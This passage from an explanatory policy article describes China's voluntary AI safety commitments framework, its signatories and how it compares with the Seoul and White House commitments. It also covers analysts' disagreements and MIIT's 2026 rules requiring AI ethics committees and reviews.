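CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) also came out at the conference. Its first five pledges are essentially the same as those of 2024, but the sixth is different and the seventh is new.

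The old sixth pledge committed companies to assessing bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI. The new version drops all these terms and calls for assessing how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk situations. It doesn't define these fields or situations. Concordia AI sees slightly more emphasis on frontier safety overall. The change also shifts the emphasis from AI escaping control to people misusing it.

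The seventh pledge is about international cooperation. Signatories would join global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They would also support public education and skills training to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not.

In the Chinese version of the introduction, self-discipline is a key to winning the trust of society, while the English version replaces "society" with "the international community". This difference suggests whom CAICT had in mind.

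CnAISDA's main job is to reach that community. Eight institutions founded it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three state-backed laboratories, CAICT, and a second think tank under MIIT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that the network exists mainly to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not appear to be set up to test models itself, although some of its members do. Having a network also means the government does not have to favor one institution. An official of China's economic planning agency confirmed at the July conference that the network had government support, but according to AI Frontiers it had no staff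 or budget of its own.

The practical work on the pledges stayed with CAICT, which promised to put the framework into practice with the signatories through disclosures and tests.

It is less clear who signed the framework. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The framework has no list of signatories, and its introduction presents it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, none of which is a commercial AI company. Companies may not have had a separate document to sign in July. DeepSeek's reported absence is therefore weak evidence that it no longer supported the pledges, and there is no evidence that it withdrew its first signature.

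### Signatures and company measures since then

No company is known to have signed since July 2025. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, still refers to 17 companies, according to China Daily. There is also no public sign that CAICT has tested whether any named company kept its pledges. Its tests of coding models covered models from three signatories, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, but measured how the models behaved, not how the companies managed risk.

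In July 2026, 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, signed a narrower pledge at the China Internet Conference, a self-discipline convention on how AI agents handle personal information. Agents often need access to a user's messages, calendar or accounts, so they can expose more personal information than a chatbot does. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said companies would have to control risks at each stage, from collecting data to storing and processing it. iFeng's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) does not mention the alliance, so the convention may be a separate CAICT project.

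Individual developers have also taken safety measures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September and October 2026 on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The first two are the kind of measure companies commit to in the pledges. But Kimi's developer was not among the 22 signatories, so companies evidently have other reasons to act, such as regulation, customers or fear of an incident.

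### How the pledges compare with those made in Seoul

The international model for the alliance's text was probably the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several countries signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at first, although the organisers had approached others. By early 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories. Singer believes the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text because the two contain similar promises and, in places, identical wording. Both sets of signatories promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety.

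The biggest difference is in what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. In Seoul, companies agreed to decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon until its safeguards work. PYMNTS reported that signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks and to avoid models whose risks they could not adequately reduce. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

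The alliance's "risk baselines" are the nearest equivalent, but signatories do not have to publish them or stop when a model fails to meet them. The six pledges also have no deadline, but they are more detailed about protecting data and infrastructure and mention open-source releases, which matter more in China because many of its best models are open. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies earlier in the decade.

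On 29 September 2026, the heads of companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on controlling frontier models. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to run them, an independent outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but China National Radio noted that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. In that respect it is no stronger than the alliance's pledges, though it does include an outside assessment, which the alliance's signatories never promised.

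### Convergence or empty promises?

Analysts disagree about how much the pledges are worth. Singer takes them seriously partly because China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. On this view, the alliance's pledges could prepare Chinese companies to accept common rules with Western ones. Singer also thinks MIIT's backing gives the pledges more weight than purely private promises. Concordia AI, which has worked with CAICT, called them the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that voluntary promises have inherent limits.

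AI Frontiers is more sceptical. It reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was "patchy". Those commitments were more specific than the alliance's pledge and set a deadline for publishing a framework. If companies did not publish a framework by then, they may not do much under a pledge that has no deadline.

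The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also found major gaps in risk disclosure and safety frameworks at Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, as well as at Meta and xAI. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral all failed. Signing the alliance's pledges clearly did not guarantee a good rating, but companies outside China did badly too, so it is hard to blame the Chinese approach in particular.

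Singer and Concordia AI disagree with AI Frontiers less than they seem to, because they mostly discuss what companies promised and how CAICT followed up, while AI Frontiers examines whether companies kept those promises. The 43 published practices show that CAICT did follow up, but they are too general to show that any one company kept its promises.

They also disagree about which risks Chinese institutions are ready to discuss. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) argues that the authorities still care mainly about information security and content, and that proposals about losing control of AI are unlikely to make much progress. It predicts more interest in stopping criminals from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which fits the rewritten sixth pledge. But Concordia AI's headlines from September 2026 include a warning from China's AI regulator about loss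 of control.

### From self-discipline to ethics reviews

MIIT and CAICT both called for more self-discipline at the alliance's plenary in February 2026. The month before, CAICT had argued in a report on AI safety governance that the industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action. TMTPost's summary of Gan Xiaobin's August speech mentions ethics reviews but not self-discipline. The summary is too short to prove a change of policy, though MIIT had by then begun to rely on more than pledges.

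On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued rules that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees. A committee must review a project before work goes ahead. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). An organisation can also have an outside service centre do the review.

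According to China Electronics News, three kinds of project need a second review by experts: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise or steer public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The experts have 30 days to respond. If the project goes ahead, the committee or service centre must normally check it again at least every six months.

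A ministry notice on 9 May launched a pilot scheme for AI ethics review. The scheme starts in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for it. The ministry wants the pilot to produce specialised review institutions, more than five standards and a database of ethics cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

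The committees resemble the safety teams in the alliance's first pledge, and a company could presumably use some of the same staff for both. That would fit Singer's argument that the alliance's voluntary work tends to come before regulation, but there is no evidence that the pledges led to the new rules.

CAICT also has a role in the mandatory system. It plans to help develop standards for ethics committees, review procedures and reviewers' skills, and has said it will explore setting up its own review centre. The rules bar a centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project. Concordia AI does not mention a similar rule to stop an institute from helping to write the standards and then reviewing companies' projects against them.
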